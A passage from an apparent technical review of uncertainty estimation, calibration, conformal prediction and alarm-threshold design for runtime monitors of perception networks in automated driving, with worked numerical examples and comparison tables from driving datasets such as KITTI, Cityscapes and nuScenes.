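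The most favourable evidence from driving images comes from Kahl, Lüth and colleagues (2024), in *ValUES*. They trained networks to label every pixel in street scenes from a video game, then tested them on real streets. To create ambiguity, they randomly swapped the labels of five classes, such as road and person, in a third of cases. As the theory predicts, the epistemic estimates distinguished the real images from the game images, and the aleatoric estimates mostly did not. But the aleatoric estimates only partially matched the artificial ambiguity, and on lung scans the epistemic estimates often captured the disagreement between doctors.

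Their test of failure detection is more relevant to a monitor. On the street scenes, the aleatoric estimates were best at finding badly labelled images, so a monitor that used only the epistemic part would have caught fewer errors. Basing the alarm on total uncertainty is safer, unless labelled data from the vehicle's own operational design domain (ODD) show that one part works better. Separating the two parts can still help an engineer decide which images to inspect, as long as nobody treats the result as a diagnosis.

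### Evidential networks

An evidential network is designed to estimate both kinds of uncertainty in a single run. It outputs amounts of evidence, which describe a distribution of possible probabilities rather than a single one. *Ev-YOLO* (Barbarit--Gaboriau, Laghmara and colleagues, 2026) converts YOLOv8, a widely used fast detector, into an evidential network.

For each class, their detector outputs an amount of evidence *e* that the object belongs to the class and an amount *f* that it doesn't. Both are zero or more. The probability and the uncertainty are then

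p = (e + 1) / (e + f + 2) and u = 2 / (e + f + 2)

With 8 units of evidence for "pedestrian" and none against, the probability is 0.9 and the uncertainty 0.2. With 80 units for and 8 against, the probability is still 0.9, but the uncertainty falls to 0.02. An ordinary score of 0.9 would not show this difference. With no evidence, the probability is 0.5 and the uncertainty 1.

The same idea works for the position of the box. YOLOv8 already represents the position of each edge as probabilities over 16 possible distances from a reference point. Barbarit--Gaboriau and colleagues replace these probabilities with evidence for each distance, and calculate the uncertainty of an edge as 16 divided by the sum of 16 and the total evidence. An edge with 48 units of evidence therefore has an uncertainty of 0.25. During training, one loss term rewards evidence for the right answer and another penalizes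 evidence for wrong ones.

Barbarit--Gaboriau and colleagues trained the standard and the evidential detector on 6,481 KITTI images and tested both on the other 1,000. They measured how well the uncertainty of the edges separated misplaced boxes from well-placed ones. AUROC rose from 0.79 for the standard detector to 0.93 for the evidential one, or 0.94 if both used entropy. But mean average precision (mAP), a measure from 0 to 100 that rewards finding objects and penalises wrong boxes, fell from 91.0 to 86.3. They call accuracy "essentially unchanged", which understates a loss of nearly five points. They trained each detector only once, so some of the difference could be chance. AUROC also covers only the boxes that a detector returns, so the 0.93 does not reflect any additional objects the evidential detector may have missed.

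They give no latency figures. The detector needs one run and only a few more outputs than the standard version, so the extra time should be small.

Critics doubt that the uncertainty of such networks measures missing knowledge. Uncertainty that reflects a lack of data should shrink towards zero as the data grow. In *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?*, Shen, Ryu and colleagues (2024) prove that the ideal output under several common training formulas does not depend on the amount of data. It follows that the total evidence settles at 1/λ, where λ is the weight the developer gives the penalty. With two classes and λ = 0.1, the evidence settles at 10 and the uncertainty at 2/12, or 0.17, whether the training set has a thousand images or a million.

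Ev-YOLO penalises only evidence for wrong answers, so this formula does not apply to it exactly. It is still sensitive to the penalty. Barbarit--Gaboriau and colleagues had to cap the weight for box edges at 0.1 because training collapsed at full weight. *Generalized Regularized Evidential Deep Learning Models* (2025) describes a similar problem in image classifiers. A strong penalty pushes many training images towards zero evidence, where the network can hardly learn from them.

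Detectors pose a further difficulty because most of an image is background. *Evidential Deep Learning for Multi-Modal Anti-UAV Detection* (2026) cites an earlier finding that this imbalance makes standard evidential training underconfident about real objects. Barbarit--Gaboriau and colleagues also report mild underconfidence.

These objections matter less if the monitor uses the uncertainty only to rank outputs. *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?* (2024) concludes that the values have no quantitative meaning but that relative comparisons can still work. An engineer can therefore set an alarm threshold on labelled data and test it like any other threshold, but a safety case should not present an uncertainty of 0.2 as a measure of how much knowledge the network lacks. Shen and colleagues suggest training several models on resampled data and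 then training one evidential network to reproduce their spread, which moves the extra computation from the car to the training phase.

### Distance and density in feature space

Another way to detect gaps in what the network has learned is to check whether the current input resembles the training data. These methods compare the network's internal features, since raw pixels are a poor basis for comparison. They commonly use the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a feature vector lies from the average for a class, relative to the usual spread. If a feature averages 5 for pedestrians with a standard deviation of 1, a value of 8 is three standard deviations away and looks suspicious, but it would be ordinary if the standard deviation were 3.

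Beemelmanns and colleagues apply the idea to individual objects. After training their detector, they run it on the training data again and store the 256-number query vector behind every correct detection. For each class, they then fit a density model, which gives high values where stored vectors are common. On the road, this model gives each detection a density between 0 and 1, and a low value means the detector was trained on few objects like it. They use the density to correct the class score and the predicted variances.

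Their more accurate density model took 9 milliseconds for a batch of 300 queries on an Nvidia A100, a data-centre processor. A simpler model took 0.6 milliseconds and calibrated almost as well. Neither model requires running the detector twice.

Density is a poor indicator of ambiguity. In the ImageNet benchmark, the Mahalanobis distance was unrelated to how much human annotators disagreed about an image. It recognised corrupted images best, but it was also the only method whose developers had tuned it on corruptions of that kind and strength. Its advantage disappeared with stronger corruption, and another density method came last. Density methods with similar theory can evidently perform differently, so a density monitor needs testing in the conditions that the car will meet.

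### Boxes, pixels and views from above

The form of the network's output determines which quantities can have an uncertainty estimate. A 2D box can have an entropy for its class and a standard deviation for each edge. A 3D box can also have standard deviations for its distance, size and heading. Separate estimates help the tracker and planner. An uncertainty of 2 metres in the distance to a stopped car affects braking, while the same uncertainty in the length of a lorry ahead may not.

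A network that labels pixels provides an uncertainty estimate for every pixel, which can be displayed as a heat map. To raise an alarm for the whole frame, the monitor must reduce perhaps two million values to one. Averaging them hides small objects. Suppose a pedestrian covers 1,000 pixels, each with 1 bit of entropy, and the rest of the image has 0.02 bits per pixel. The pedestrian raises the average from 0.02 to only about 0.0205.

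Kahl and colleagues compared several methods of combining the values. One method slides a small window across the image and keeps the highest total, which in this example would locate the pedestrian. Another averages only the pixel values above a threshold. The best method varied between datasets, and this choice sometimes mattered more than the choice of uncertainty method. Trying several takes little compute because the network doesn't have to run again.

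Many driving systems combine their camera images into a bird's-eye view, a map of the surroundings seen from above and divided into cells. Each cell can have its own uncertainty estimate, just as a pixel can. *NRSeg* (2025) points out that evidential methods usually assume each cell belongs to exactly one class, but a lane marking lies on a drivable surface, so both labels are correct. Earlier systems avoided this conflict by handling one class at a time. *NRSeg* instead adds a module that works with groups of classes that exclude each other locally. Another option would be to estimate separate evidence for and against each class, as Ev-YOLO does.

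### Accuracy, calibration and latency on driving data

Published results are hard to compare because methods use different measures of uncertainty. Manchingal (2025), in *Epistemic Deep Learning*, notes that some use mutual information and others variance, and proposes a common measure for classifiers. The most useful comparisons therefore change only the uncertainty method and keep the detector and data the same.

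Yang and colleagues did this on Cityscapes, with 2,975 street images for training and 500 for testing. All methods used the same encoder and clustering. The calibration error in the table is the average gap between confidence and correctness. The quality score combines accuracy with how well the stated uncertainty fits the errors in class and position.

| Method (Yang and colleagues) | mAP | Calibration error (points) | Quality score | Decoder time |
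|---|---|---|---|---|
| One run | 37.8 | 11.8 | 9.4 | 10.7 ms |
| Monte Carlo dropout, five samples in parallel | 38.5 | 10.9 | 18.9 | 18.4 ms |
| Deep ensemble, five decoders | 38.8 | 9.8 | 19.3 | 53.4 ms |
| Five query groups | 38.7 | 10.4 | 18.8 | 18.4 ms |
| Five query groups with dropout | 39.2 | 10.4 | 21.4 | 18.4 ms |

The ensemble had the best calibration, but the methods that need less computation came close. The single run has a low quality score mainly because it provides no uncertainty about position. The times cover only the decoder and were measured on a workstation graphics card, and a car's computer may be much slower. This ensemble also needs less computation than a full one because its members share the encoder. Five complete detectors would have about 216 million parameters, compared with 89 million in this version and 43 million in a single detector.

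In the stopped-car scenario, the ensemble's extra 43 milliseconds would delay the alarm by less than half a frame. Sustained load is the greater difficulty, because at ten frames a second, the encoder, the decoder and any other software on the same processor must share 100 milliseconds per frame.

Beemelmanns and colleagues obtained very different results for 3D boxes on nuScenes, a larger set of urban drives. The table gives their figures for the camera-based detector before calibration. The position gap is the difference between the stated and actual coverage of the intervals for the box centre.

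| Method (Beemelmanns and colleagues) | mAP | Calibration error (points) | Position gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One run with predicted variance | 38.3 | 8.6 | 4.4 |
| Monte Carlo dropout, six runs | 36.9 | 9.5 | 35.9 |
| Deep ensemble, six networks | 33.2 | 9.1 | 28.9 |

Running six networks made the detector less accurate than running one. Beemelmanns and colleagues blame the clustering, which merged neighbouring objects in scenes with many closely spaced traffic cones and barriers. Changing the clustering method or the number of runs didn't help. Another probable reason for the large position gaps is that the intervals came only from the scatter of the boxes and left out the variance within each prediction, which the law of total variance would add.

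An ensemble that works well on one detector can be useless on another. For a crowded 3D scene, predicted variance with a density check currently looks like the better starting point because it needs only one run and no clustering. For 2D boxes from a DETR-type detector, several query groups offer most of an ensemble's benefit in about a third of the decoder time. Engineers should count merged and lost objects before trusting either result on a new dataset.

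### Objects that leave no box

The most important error in the stopped-car scenario was a missed car. None of the box-based estimates covers this error, because a missed car has no box, and the average uncertainty over the remaining boxes may still be low.

Repeated runs can help find some missed objects. If one run in five detects a pedestrian with a score of 0.7, the clustering method of Yang and colleagues gives a final score of 0.14, and a typical threshold of 0.3 would then remove the pedestrian. The monitor should therefore read the clusters before thresholding and treat a weak cluster in the vehicle's path as a possible missed object. This fails when all the runs miss the same object, which is likely if they share an encoder that has already lost the information about it.

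A second network can learn to predict a detector's misses directly, as Keser and Knoll's monitor does using the detector's inner layers. Some monitors also indicate where the missed object might be. Rahman and colleagues describe one that examines particular locations in the detector's feature map, and another that marks the image patches where a robot's vision system is likely to miss an obstacle or detect one that isn't there. The location lets the planner ignore a suspected miss on the far pavement and brake for one in the car's lane. Because these networks learn from past misses, they may fail to predict kinds of misses absent from their training data.

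Other monitors predict the quality of the detector's output for the whole frame. Rahman and colleagues describe one system in which a network estimates the detector's mean average precision over a sliding window of images, and another in which a network predicts whether the precision for a single image will fall below a set limit. Such a monitor can flag poor detection in glare, for instance. It is less suited to catching a single missed car on an otherwise easy street, because one miss among twenty objects barely changes the average. Average precision also gives a missed car 80 metres away in another lane the same weight as one directly ahead.

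A dense map can provide an uncertainty estimate even where the detector misses a car and outputs no box, because the network labels every pixel or every cell of a bird's-eye view. If it splits the probability between "road" and "vehicle" where the car stands, the entropy there is high and the monitor can compare that area with the planned path. But if the network confidently labels the car as road, the entropy is low and the map doesn't reveal the error. A dense map from a separate network is more useful than one that shares the detector's features, because the separate network is less likely to fail when the detector does.

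A second sensor can help even when the camera detector confidently misses an object. If lidar points rise from the road 30 metres ahead and the detector reports nothing there, the monitor can raise an alarm without identifying the object. This check works only if the lidar detects the object, and rain or a dark, reflective surface can weaken its returns. It also adds false alarms from spray, plants and other harmless things.

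For the stopped-car requirement, a sensible design would combine a geometric check in the vehicle's own lane with a miss predictor for the whole frame. Uncertainty estimates for boxes would still help detect wrong distances and wrong classes. Developers should report the share of missed objects that each part catches, because the AUROC for boxes does not measure missed objects.

### Driving models without an object list

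End-to-end driving models turn sensor data directly into a steering angle, a speed or a planned path. They need not output object detections, and without them a monitor cannot count missed pedestrians or check the distance to a car. Developers usually measure error by comparing the model's output with what a human driver did, although another action might have been just as safe.

Methods that rely on repeated runs still work, because the monitor can run the model several times with dropout and measure how much the steering angles or paths differ. Rahman and colleagues report an early driving simulator experiment in which mutual information was a promising sign of an approaching crash. Feature-based methods also apply, because they need only the model's internal features, not an object list.

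Disagreement between paths can be misleading. Suppose a van blocks the lane, and one run steers 5 degrees to the left while another steers 5 degrees to the right. Both could be safe, but their average leads straight into the van, so the fallback should not be to follow the average path. If all the runs fail to detect the van, their paths will all lead into it and the disagreement will be close to zero.

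A separate network can also learn to predict when the driving model will fail. Rahman and colleagues describe one that uses the front camera to classify current conditions as safe or hazardous for a driving model that chooses speed and steering angle. Another predicts steering errors from a map of the image regions that influenced the driving model. Both learn from recorded differences between the model and a human driver, so a warning means that the model will probably deviate from what the human would do, which may or may not be dangerous.

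*Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving* (2025) uses uncertainty for testing rather than live monitoring. It weights a model's errors on recorded drives by the model's uncertainty to predict how well the model will drive. The weighted errors had a correlation with the driving score of 0.69 using uncertainty from dropout and 0.80 using uncertainty from an ensemble. These results suggest that uncertainty contains useful information about end-to-end models, but they don't establish that an alarm would come in time to prevent a particular crash.

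Until there is such evidence, a monitor for an end-to-end model should not rely on the model's uncertainty alone. A separate detector or a lidar check can test whether the planned path crosses an obstacle, which provides part of the object list that the driving model lacks. The vehicle then needs this extra perception system, and the requirements for missed objects apply to that system instead.

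## Turning a score into an error probability with a stated confidence

Engineers use a calibration set, which is labelled data kept out of training, to convert an uncertainty score into an error probability. They need this step because an entropy of 0.53 bits, for example, does not by itself show how often the perception network is wrong at that value. They also use the calibration set to calculate how far the true error rate might exceed the measured one. Alternatively, they can fix an acceptable error rate first and then calculate how wide a margin the output needs.

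### Calibration error

The most common measure is the expected calibration error. Engineers sort the outputs into bins by confidence, compare the average confidence in each bin with the share of correct outputs, and average the gaps:

calibration error = Σ (nₖ / N) × |accuracyₖ − confidenceₖ|

Here nₖ is the number of outputs in bin k and N is the total. Suppose 300 boxes have an average confidence of 0.9 and 240 of them are correct, while another 100 have an average confidence of 0.6 and 60 are correct. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 0.1 and 0, so the calibration error is (300/400) × 0.1 = 0.075, or 7.5 percentage points.

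The same calculation works for a monitor's error probabilities, but a monitor with a perfect result can still be useless. Suppose the network errs in 100 of 1,000 frames. A monitor that outputs "10 per cent" for every frame has a calibration error of zero, because its output matches the network's error rate. But the output is the same whether or not the network errs, so any alarm based on it would sound for every frame or for none.

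### The Brier score

The Brier score exposes such a monitor. It is the average of (p − o)², where p is the stated error probability and o is 1 if an error occurred and 0 otherwise. Lower is better. If engineers group the frames by stated probability, the score splits exactly into three terms:

Brier score = variance − resolution + unreliability

variance = r(1 − r)

resolution = Σ (nₖ / N) × (rₖ − r)²

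unreliability = Σ (nₖ / N) × (pₖ − rₖ)²

In these formulas, r is the overall error rate, rₖ is the error rate in group k and pₖ is the probability the monitor states for that group. The variance depends only on how often the network errs. A monitor scores better when it finds groups whose error rates differ (resolution) and worse when it states the wrong rate for a group (unreliability).

Suppose a second monitor divides the same 1,000 frames into 800 easy ones, containing 20 errors, and 200 hard ones, containing 80. It assigns an error probability of 5 per cent to the easy frames and 30 per cent to the hard ones, although the true error rates are 2.5 and 40 per cent.

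| Monitor | Calibration error | Variance | Resolution | Unreliability | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always states 10% | 0 | 0.09 | 0 | 0 | 0.09 |
| States 5% or 30% | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.0225 | 0.0025 | 0.07 |
| States 2.5% or 40% | 0 | 0.09 | 0.0225 | 0 | 0.0675 |

Calibration error ranks the useless monitor above the informative one, but the Brier score ranks them the other way around. The last row shows that recalibration can add little here. It removes the unreliability, but improving the resolution requires a better uncertainty estimate.

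Brier scores from different datasets are not comparable, because the variance of the error outcome changes with the error rate. On a dataset with errors in 2 per cent of frames, even a monitor that always predicts a 2 per cent error probability would score 0.0196.

### Temperature scaling

Temperature scaling corrects an overconfident classifier by dividing all its raw scores by one number, the temperature T, before the softmax. At T = 2, the earlier raw scores of 2 for "pedestrian" and 0 for "cyclist" become 1 and 0, and the pedestrian's probability falls from 0.88 to 0.73. Engineers choose the T that minimises the average of −ln p over the calibration set, where p is the probability the classifier gives the true class. If predictions like this one were right 73 per cent of the time, T would be close to 2. The highest-scoring class stays the same, so the method does not affect accuracy.

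Temperature scaling has only one parameter, which limits what it can correct. *Systematic Evaluation of Uncertainty Calibration in Pretrained Object Detectors* (Huseljic, Herde and colleagues, 2024) cites a finding that it improves the probability of the top class but leaves those of the other classes poorly calibrated. In the paper's example, a detector assigns 0.6 to "pedestrian" and 0.4 to "e-scooter driver". A planner needs the second probability too, because an e-scooter moves much faster than a pedestrian.

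Isotonic regression is more flexible because it fits a rising step function from scores to observed frequencies, so it can lower the high scores and leave the middle ones alone. *On Calibration of Object Detectors* (Kuzucu, Oksuz et al., 2024) tested it on a DETR-type detector for everyday photographs. Fitting it on images from the detector's own dataset cut the calibration error from 12.8 to 1.3 points, but fitting it on a different collection of photographs raised the error to 14.2 points. In driving, a calibration set from roads unlike those where the car operates could likewise make the error larger than it was without calibration.

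The detector may also just need more training. On the Cityscapes street images, Kuzucu and colleagues trained the same type of detector four times longer than earlier researchers had, and on larger images. Without any calibration method, their detector had a calibration error of 2.9 points, compared with 13.8 in the earlier work. Its average precision was also higher, at 36.1 compared with 26.8.

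### Which boxes count

A classifier gives one answer per image, but a detector can return hundreds of boxes, most with very low scores. Suppose a detector returns 1,000 boxes with a score of 0.01, 1 per cent of them correct, and 100 boxes with a score of 0.9, 70 per cent of them correct. The calibration error is 1.8 points over all the boxes, but 20 points over those scoring above a threshold of 0.3. The higher figure is the relevant one because the planner receives only the boxes above the threshold.

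The choice of score threshold can reverse a comparison between detectors. Many researchers compute calibration error on boxes scoring above 0.3. Kuzucu and colleagues compared five detectors, and the one that was worst calibrated at that threshold was the best calibrated at 0.7. Huseljic and colleagues cite evidence that removing duplicate boxes worsens calibration. Engineers should therefore calibrate the boxes that remain after all filtering, at the threshold the car will use.

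The calculation leaves out missed objects. *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?* tested detectors trained only on clear daytime scenes. The smallest, YOLOv8n, found 49 per cent of buses in clear weather and 9 per cent at night, although the night images contained only 57 buses. Its calibration error still fell slightly, from 1.6 to 1.4 points, while DETR's rose from 44 to 58 points. The two detectors may differ partly because they return different numbers of low-score boxes.

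A low average calibration error over many boxes can also hide a larger error in one weather condition. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* trained a set of decision trees to estimate the probability that a box contains a real object, using the box's score, size, position and overlap with other boxes, along with values from inside the detector. On held-out BDD100K images, the calibration error was 0.11 points. But the training images had about 150 boxes each, so low-score boxes probably dominate this average. In fog, 17 per cent of the boxes given a probability of around 9 per cent contained a real object.

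### What counts as correct

Most evaluations count a box as correct if its class is right and its overlap with the true box exceeds 0.5. Under this rule, even a perfectly calibrated confidence does not indicate how well the box fits. Oksuz, Joy and Dokania (2023), in *Towards Building Self-Aware Object Detectors via Reliable Uncertainty Quantification and Calibration*, criticised calibration measures that do not cover both class and position.

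Kuzucu and colleagues propose setting the confidence equal to the expected overlap, counted as zero for a phantom object. This confidence gives a tracker more detail, but it is not an error probability. An average overlap of 0.5 could come from loose boxes around real objects or from perfect boxes mixed with an equal number of phantoms, and the car should respond differently to each. For a monitor, it is safer to define the error based on the hazard. In the stopped-car scenario, an error might be a distance estimate wrong by more than 2 metres.

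*Multivariate Confidence Calibration for Object Detection* (2020) corrects for differences between image regions and object sizes by using the box's two position coordinates, width and height as well as its confidence. Dividing each of these five quantities into only three ranges produces 243 combinations, so 10,000 labelled boxes would leave about 41 for each on average. Smooth correction curves worked better than separate counts in this case, probably because they need less data.

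### An upper bound on the error rate

A measured error rate can be low by luck. Suppose the network makes no errors in 1,000 independent cases. If its true error rate were u, the probability of such a clean result would be (1 − u)¹⁰⁰⁰. At u = 0.5 per cent, this is about 1 in 150, and at 1 per cent about 1 in 23,000. The upper bound at 99.9 per cent confidence is the rate at which the probability drops to 0.1 per cent:

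(1 − u)¹⁰⁰⁰ = 0.001, so u = 1 − 0.001^(1/1000) ≈ 0.0069

Engineers can therefore claim with 99.9 per cent confidence that the error rate is below about 0.69 per cent. This confidence level means that if they repeated the whole test many times with fresh data, the bound would fall below the true error rate in at most one in 1,000 tests.

If the test contains k errors in n cases, the bound is the u that solves

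Σ C(n, i) uⁱ (1 − u)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = 0.001, summed over i from 0 to k

The left side is the probability of seeing k errors or fewer. In the earlier example, 12 misperceptions in 400 frames of light rain give a measured rate of 3 per cent. If the frames were independent, the bound would be about 6.6 per cent. Uncertainty wrappers apply this kind of bound to each leaf of a decision tree.

Engineers sometimes use a normal approximation instead, but it is too optimistic for small samples and gives a margin of zero when there are no errors. For crowded scenes, Salay and colleagues added a margin that raised the estimated miss rate from 4.5 to 11 per cent at 99 per cent confidence, which matches such an approximation. The exact bound for the same data, 3 misses in 67 frames, is about 14 per cent.

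Strict claims need a great deal of data, and a single error makes them about a third more expensive.

| Claimed error rate, at 99.9% confidence | Cases needed with no errors | Cases needed with one error |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1% | 688 | about 920 |
| Below 0.1% | about 6,900 | about 9,200 |
| Below 0.01% | about 69,000 | about 92,300 |

### Why video frames are not independent cases

Errors tend to recur in frames of the same car, so 1,000 frames recorded in 100 seconds do not support a bound of 0.69 per cent. Suppose the frames show 20 stopped cars, in 50 frames each, and the detector either recognises a car in all its frames or misses it in all of them. The test then contains 20 independent cases, and with no errors the bound is 1 − 0.001^(1/20), or 29 per cent.

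Real frames are usually less strongly related. If ρ is the correlation between errors in two frames of the same car and m is the number of frames per car, an average over N frames is about as precise as one over N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent frames. With a correlation of only 0.1, the 1,000 frames are equivalent to about 170 independent ones, and the bound rises to roughly 4 per cent. But ρ cannot be estimated from an error-free test, so counting each car as one case is safer.

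For the stopped-car requirement, claiming an error probability of 0.01 per cent would then require 69,000 stops without an error. At two stops per kilometre, that is about 35,000 kilometres of labelled driving, which has to be on roads similar to those where the car will operate.

The same problem arises when engineers divide recorded images into a calibration set and a test set. If near-duplicate images end up in both, the test mostly repeats the calibration and the result is too optimistic. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* avoids this by keeping near-duplicate images in the same set.

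### Split conformal prediction

Split conformal prediction starts from an error allowance and calculates a range of possible answers that should contain the truth often enough. Angelopoulos and Bates (2022), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, describe the procedure. With 999 calibration objects and an allowance of 10 per cent, it works like this:

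1. Choose a score that is larger when the network's output fits the truth less well. For the left edge of a box, this can be the error in pixels.
2. Calculate the score for each of the 999 calibration objects.
3. Sort the scores and find the threshold. For n scores and an allowance α, this is the score at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. Here 1,000 × 0.9 = 900, so it is the 900th smallest score.
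4. For a new output, keep every possible answer whose score would not exceed the threshold.

If the 900th smallest error is 14 pixels and the detector places the left edge of a pedestrian's box at pixel 600, the interval runs from 586 to 614.

This works because, when the new object's unknown score is added to the other 999, it is equally likely to take any rank from 1 to 1,000, provided that all the objects come from the same source in no particular order. The new score stays within the threshold if its rank is 900 or lower, which has a probability of 90 per cent. This holds regardless of how the errors are distributed or how good the network is.

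For classification, the score can be one minus the softmax output for the true class. If the threshold is 0.7, the method keeps every class with an output of at least 0.3. The detector in the e-scooter example would then return both "pedestrian" and "e-scooter driver", and the planner could prepare for either.

A poor network still satisfies the guarantee, but its answers are too broad to be useful. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* describes a probable example, a published conformal detector for everyday photographs whose software appears to have put boxes in the wrong places. The published rate of position errors was still 4.9 per cent, within the 5 per cent limit, but the boxes had to be enlarged by a factor of 4.54, compared with 1.24 in a rerun that largely avoided the fault.

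### Covering a whole bounding box

If each of a box's four edges has its own 90 per cent interval, the chance that at least one interval misses its edge can be as high as 40 per cent. This worst case occurs when no two intervals ever miss together. To keep the chance to at most 10 per cent, engineers can allow 2.5 per cent per edge and use the 975th smallest of 999 scores for each. They can also take the largest of the four edge errors as a single score, in which case the 900th smallest is enough.

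Fixed margins are too wide for easy objects and too narrow for hard ones. Dividing each error by the detector's predicted standard deviation before sorting makes the margins scale with that deviation. If the resulting threshold is 1.8, an edge with a predicted standard deviation of 3 pixels gets a margin of 5.4 pixels, and an edge with a standard deviation of 12 pixels gets a margin of 21.6 pixels.

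Ries, Kassem Sbeyti and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Object Detection with Conformal Prediction*, compared fixed and adaptive margins on three driving datasets, repeatedly splitting the boxes in each at random into calibration and test sets. They allowed a 10 per cent error rate per edge, which guarantees only 60 per cent coverage for the whole box. The overlap in the table is between the true box and the enlarged box.

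| Dataset | Coverage, fixed margins | Coverage, adaptive margins | Overlap, fixed margins | Overlap, adaptive margins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI | 75% | 72% | 75% | 80% |
| BDD100K | 74% | 72% | 43% | 46% |
| CODA | 72% | 70% | 45% | 51% |

Coverage exceeded 60 per cent everywhere because errors at different edges tend to occur together. Adaptive margins fitted better but slightly reduced coverage. On BDD100K, though, an overlap of 46 per cent means the enlarged box had roughly twice the area of the object, which could make a free lane look blocked.

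CODA contains scenes that are less familiar to a detector trained on BDD100K. Ries and colleagues recalibrated the detector with boxes from CODA, so their result does not show that margins calculated on one dataset remain valid on another.

### What the guarantee leaves out

The guarantee requires exchangeable data, meaning that every ordering of the calibration cases and the new case is equally likely. Consecutive frames violate this, and so does a calibration set from summer if the car drives in winter. Some conformal methods adapt to such shifts, but they require further assumptions.

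Even with exchangeable data, the 90 per cent is an average over all conditions. Suppose 95 per cent of frames are clear, with 92 per cent coverage, and 5 per cent are foggy, with 52 per cent coverage. The average is 90 per cent, so the guarantee holds, but in fog the interval fails almost half the time. The figure also doesn't apply to any particular object, and the interval may fail every time for a rare type of trailer.

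The figure is also an average over the calibration sets that engineers might have collected. Sánchez-Domínguez, Lacasa and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets*, warn that one small calibration set can give much lower coverage than the average. With 99 scores and a 10 per cent allowance, about one calibration set in 100 gives coverage below 82 per cent. With 999 scores, that threshold rises to just under 88 per cent. Because the conformal figure is an average, an allowance of 0.01 per cent needs only 9,999 scores, while the binomial claim needs 69,000 cases.

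Engineers can add a stated confidence by calibrating with a stricter allowance than the one they report. In *Perceive With Confidence*, Dixit, Mei and colleagues (2024) did this for a four-legged robot that walks around furniture indoors. They chose the allowance so that the guarantee would hold for 99 per cent of possible calibration sets.

They also treated each environment, rather than each image, as one case. Its score was the smallest enlargement that made the detector's boxes cover every obstacle from all the sampled viewpoints. In 100 new simulated environments, the share of environments with a missed obstacle stayed below the allowed limit at every level tested. When they averaged errors over viewpoints instead, the share exceeded the limit every time. A driving version could treat each approach to a stopped car as one case, though moving traffic would make it harder to cover every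 viewpoint.

### Including missed objects

The results of Ries and colleagues apply only to detected objects. To include misses, engineers can calibrate the detector's confidence threshold itself. For each calibration image they calculate the share of objects missed at a given threshold. They then choose the highest threshold that satisfies

(n × average miss share + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ miss budget

The added 1 represents an extra image in which the detector misses everything. With 99 calibration images and a budget of 20 per cent, the average miss share on those images may be at most 19.2 per cent. The expected miss share on a new, exchangeable image then stays within the budget.

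*Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* applied this method to a YOLOv8 detector trained on everyday photographs. On BDD100K, a threshold calibrated on clear days to miss at most 20 per cent of objects missed 28 to 36 per cent at night. Separate thresholds for the night conditions brought the misses back within the limit but produced 43 to 117 false boxes per image, far too many for a planner to brake for. On DAWN, a smaller set of traffic images in bad weather, separate thresholds kept misses just below 20 per cent with 1.6 to 6.2 false boxes per image.

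Separate thresholds also require the car to detect the current condition, and the project's camera-based weather estimators could not reliably identify fog. The detector missed 11 to 18 per cent of objects even at a score threshold of 0.001. Calibration cannot bring the miss share below that level, so a stricter limit on misses would need a better detector or another sensor.

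## Setting the alarm and the vehicle's response

For an error probability to affect how the car drives, engineers must choose the threshold at which the monitor raises an alarm and decide how the vehicle responds. A lower threshold catches more misperceptions but also causes more false alarms. How many false alarms are tolerable depends on the response. Leaving slightly more room around a parked van does little harm, but needless hard braking on a motorway can cause a crash.

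### Scoring an alarm

The detection rate is the share of misperceptions that trigger an alarm from the monitor, and the false-alarm rate is the share of correct outputs that trigger one. At ten frames a second, a car processes 36,000 frames an hour. If the outputs for nearly all of them are correct, a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent produces about 360 false alarms an hour, or one every ten seconds. Cheng calls this rate unacceptable for automated driving, but found that some monitors with no false alarms hardly ever gave a warning.

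These rates leave out timing. The 360 false alarms could be spread over the hour or form a single 36-second alarm in a tunnel. An alarm that comes too late to prevent a crash raises the detection rate as much as an early one.

AUROC is the probability that a monitor ranks a random error frame as more suspicious than a random correct one. It covers all thresholds, including many that no car could use. Suppose monitor A ranks half of the errors above every correct frame and mixes the other half randomly among the correct frames. Monitor B ranks half of the correct frames below every error and mixes the other half randomly among the errors. Both have an AUROC of 0.75, but at a false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent, A detects 50 per cent of the errors and B only 0.2 per cent. Engineers should therefore compare detection rates at the false-alarm rate they can accept.

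A risk-coverage curve plots risk, the error rate among the frames the monitor accepts, against coverage, the share of frames it accepts. The monitor rejects the most suspicious frames first. In the earlier example of 1,000 frames, 800 easy frames contained 20 errors and 200 hard ones contained 80. Accepting every frame gives a risk of 10 per cent, while accepting only the easy ones reduces coverage to 80 per cent and risk to 2.5 per cent.

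The curve does not show what the car does during the rejected frames. Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022) point out in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* that coverage and risk cannot represent the harm a wrong rejection may do to safety or the journey's progress.

### Rare hazards make most alarms false

If 0.1 per cent of frames contain a hazardous misperception and perception is correct in the rest, an hour of driving at 10 frames per second contains 36 hazardous frames and 35,964 correct ones. A monitor with a 90 per cent detection rate and a 5 per cent false-alarm rate flags about 32 of the hazardous frames and 1,798 of the correct ones, so only about 1.8 per cent of its alarms are right.

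For half of the alarms to be correct, engineers would have to cut the false-alarm rate to 0.09 per cent without losing detections. They can easily miss this problem in testing, because the unchanged monitor would be correct in 95 per cent of its alarms on a test set where half of the frames contained errors.

### Choosing the threshold

With a calibrated probability, engineers can derive the threshold from the harms involved. Let p be the probability of a hazardous misperception, m the harm if the car ignores one, and c the harm of a needless response. If the response would prevent all of the harm m, the car should respond when

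p × m > (1 − p) × c, or p > c / (c + m)

If ignoring an error is 1,000 times as harmful as slowing down needlessly, the car should slow down once the probability of an error, p, exceeds 0.1 per cent. If ignoring the error is only 20 times as harmful as braking hard needlessly, the car should brake hard only once p exceeds 4.8 per cent. One monitor can therefore use several thresholds, with the lowest triggering the mildest response.

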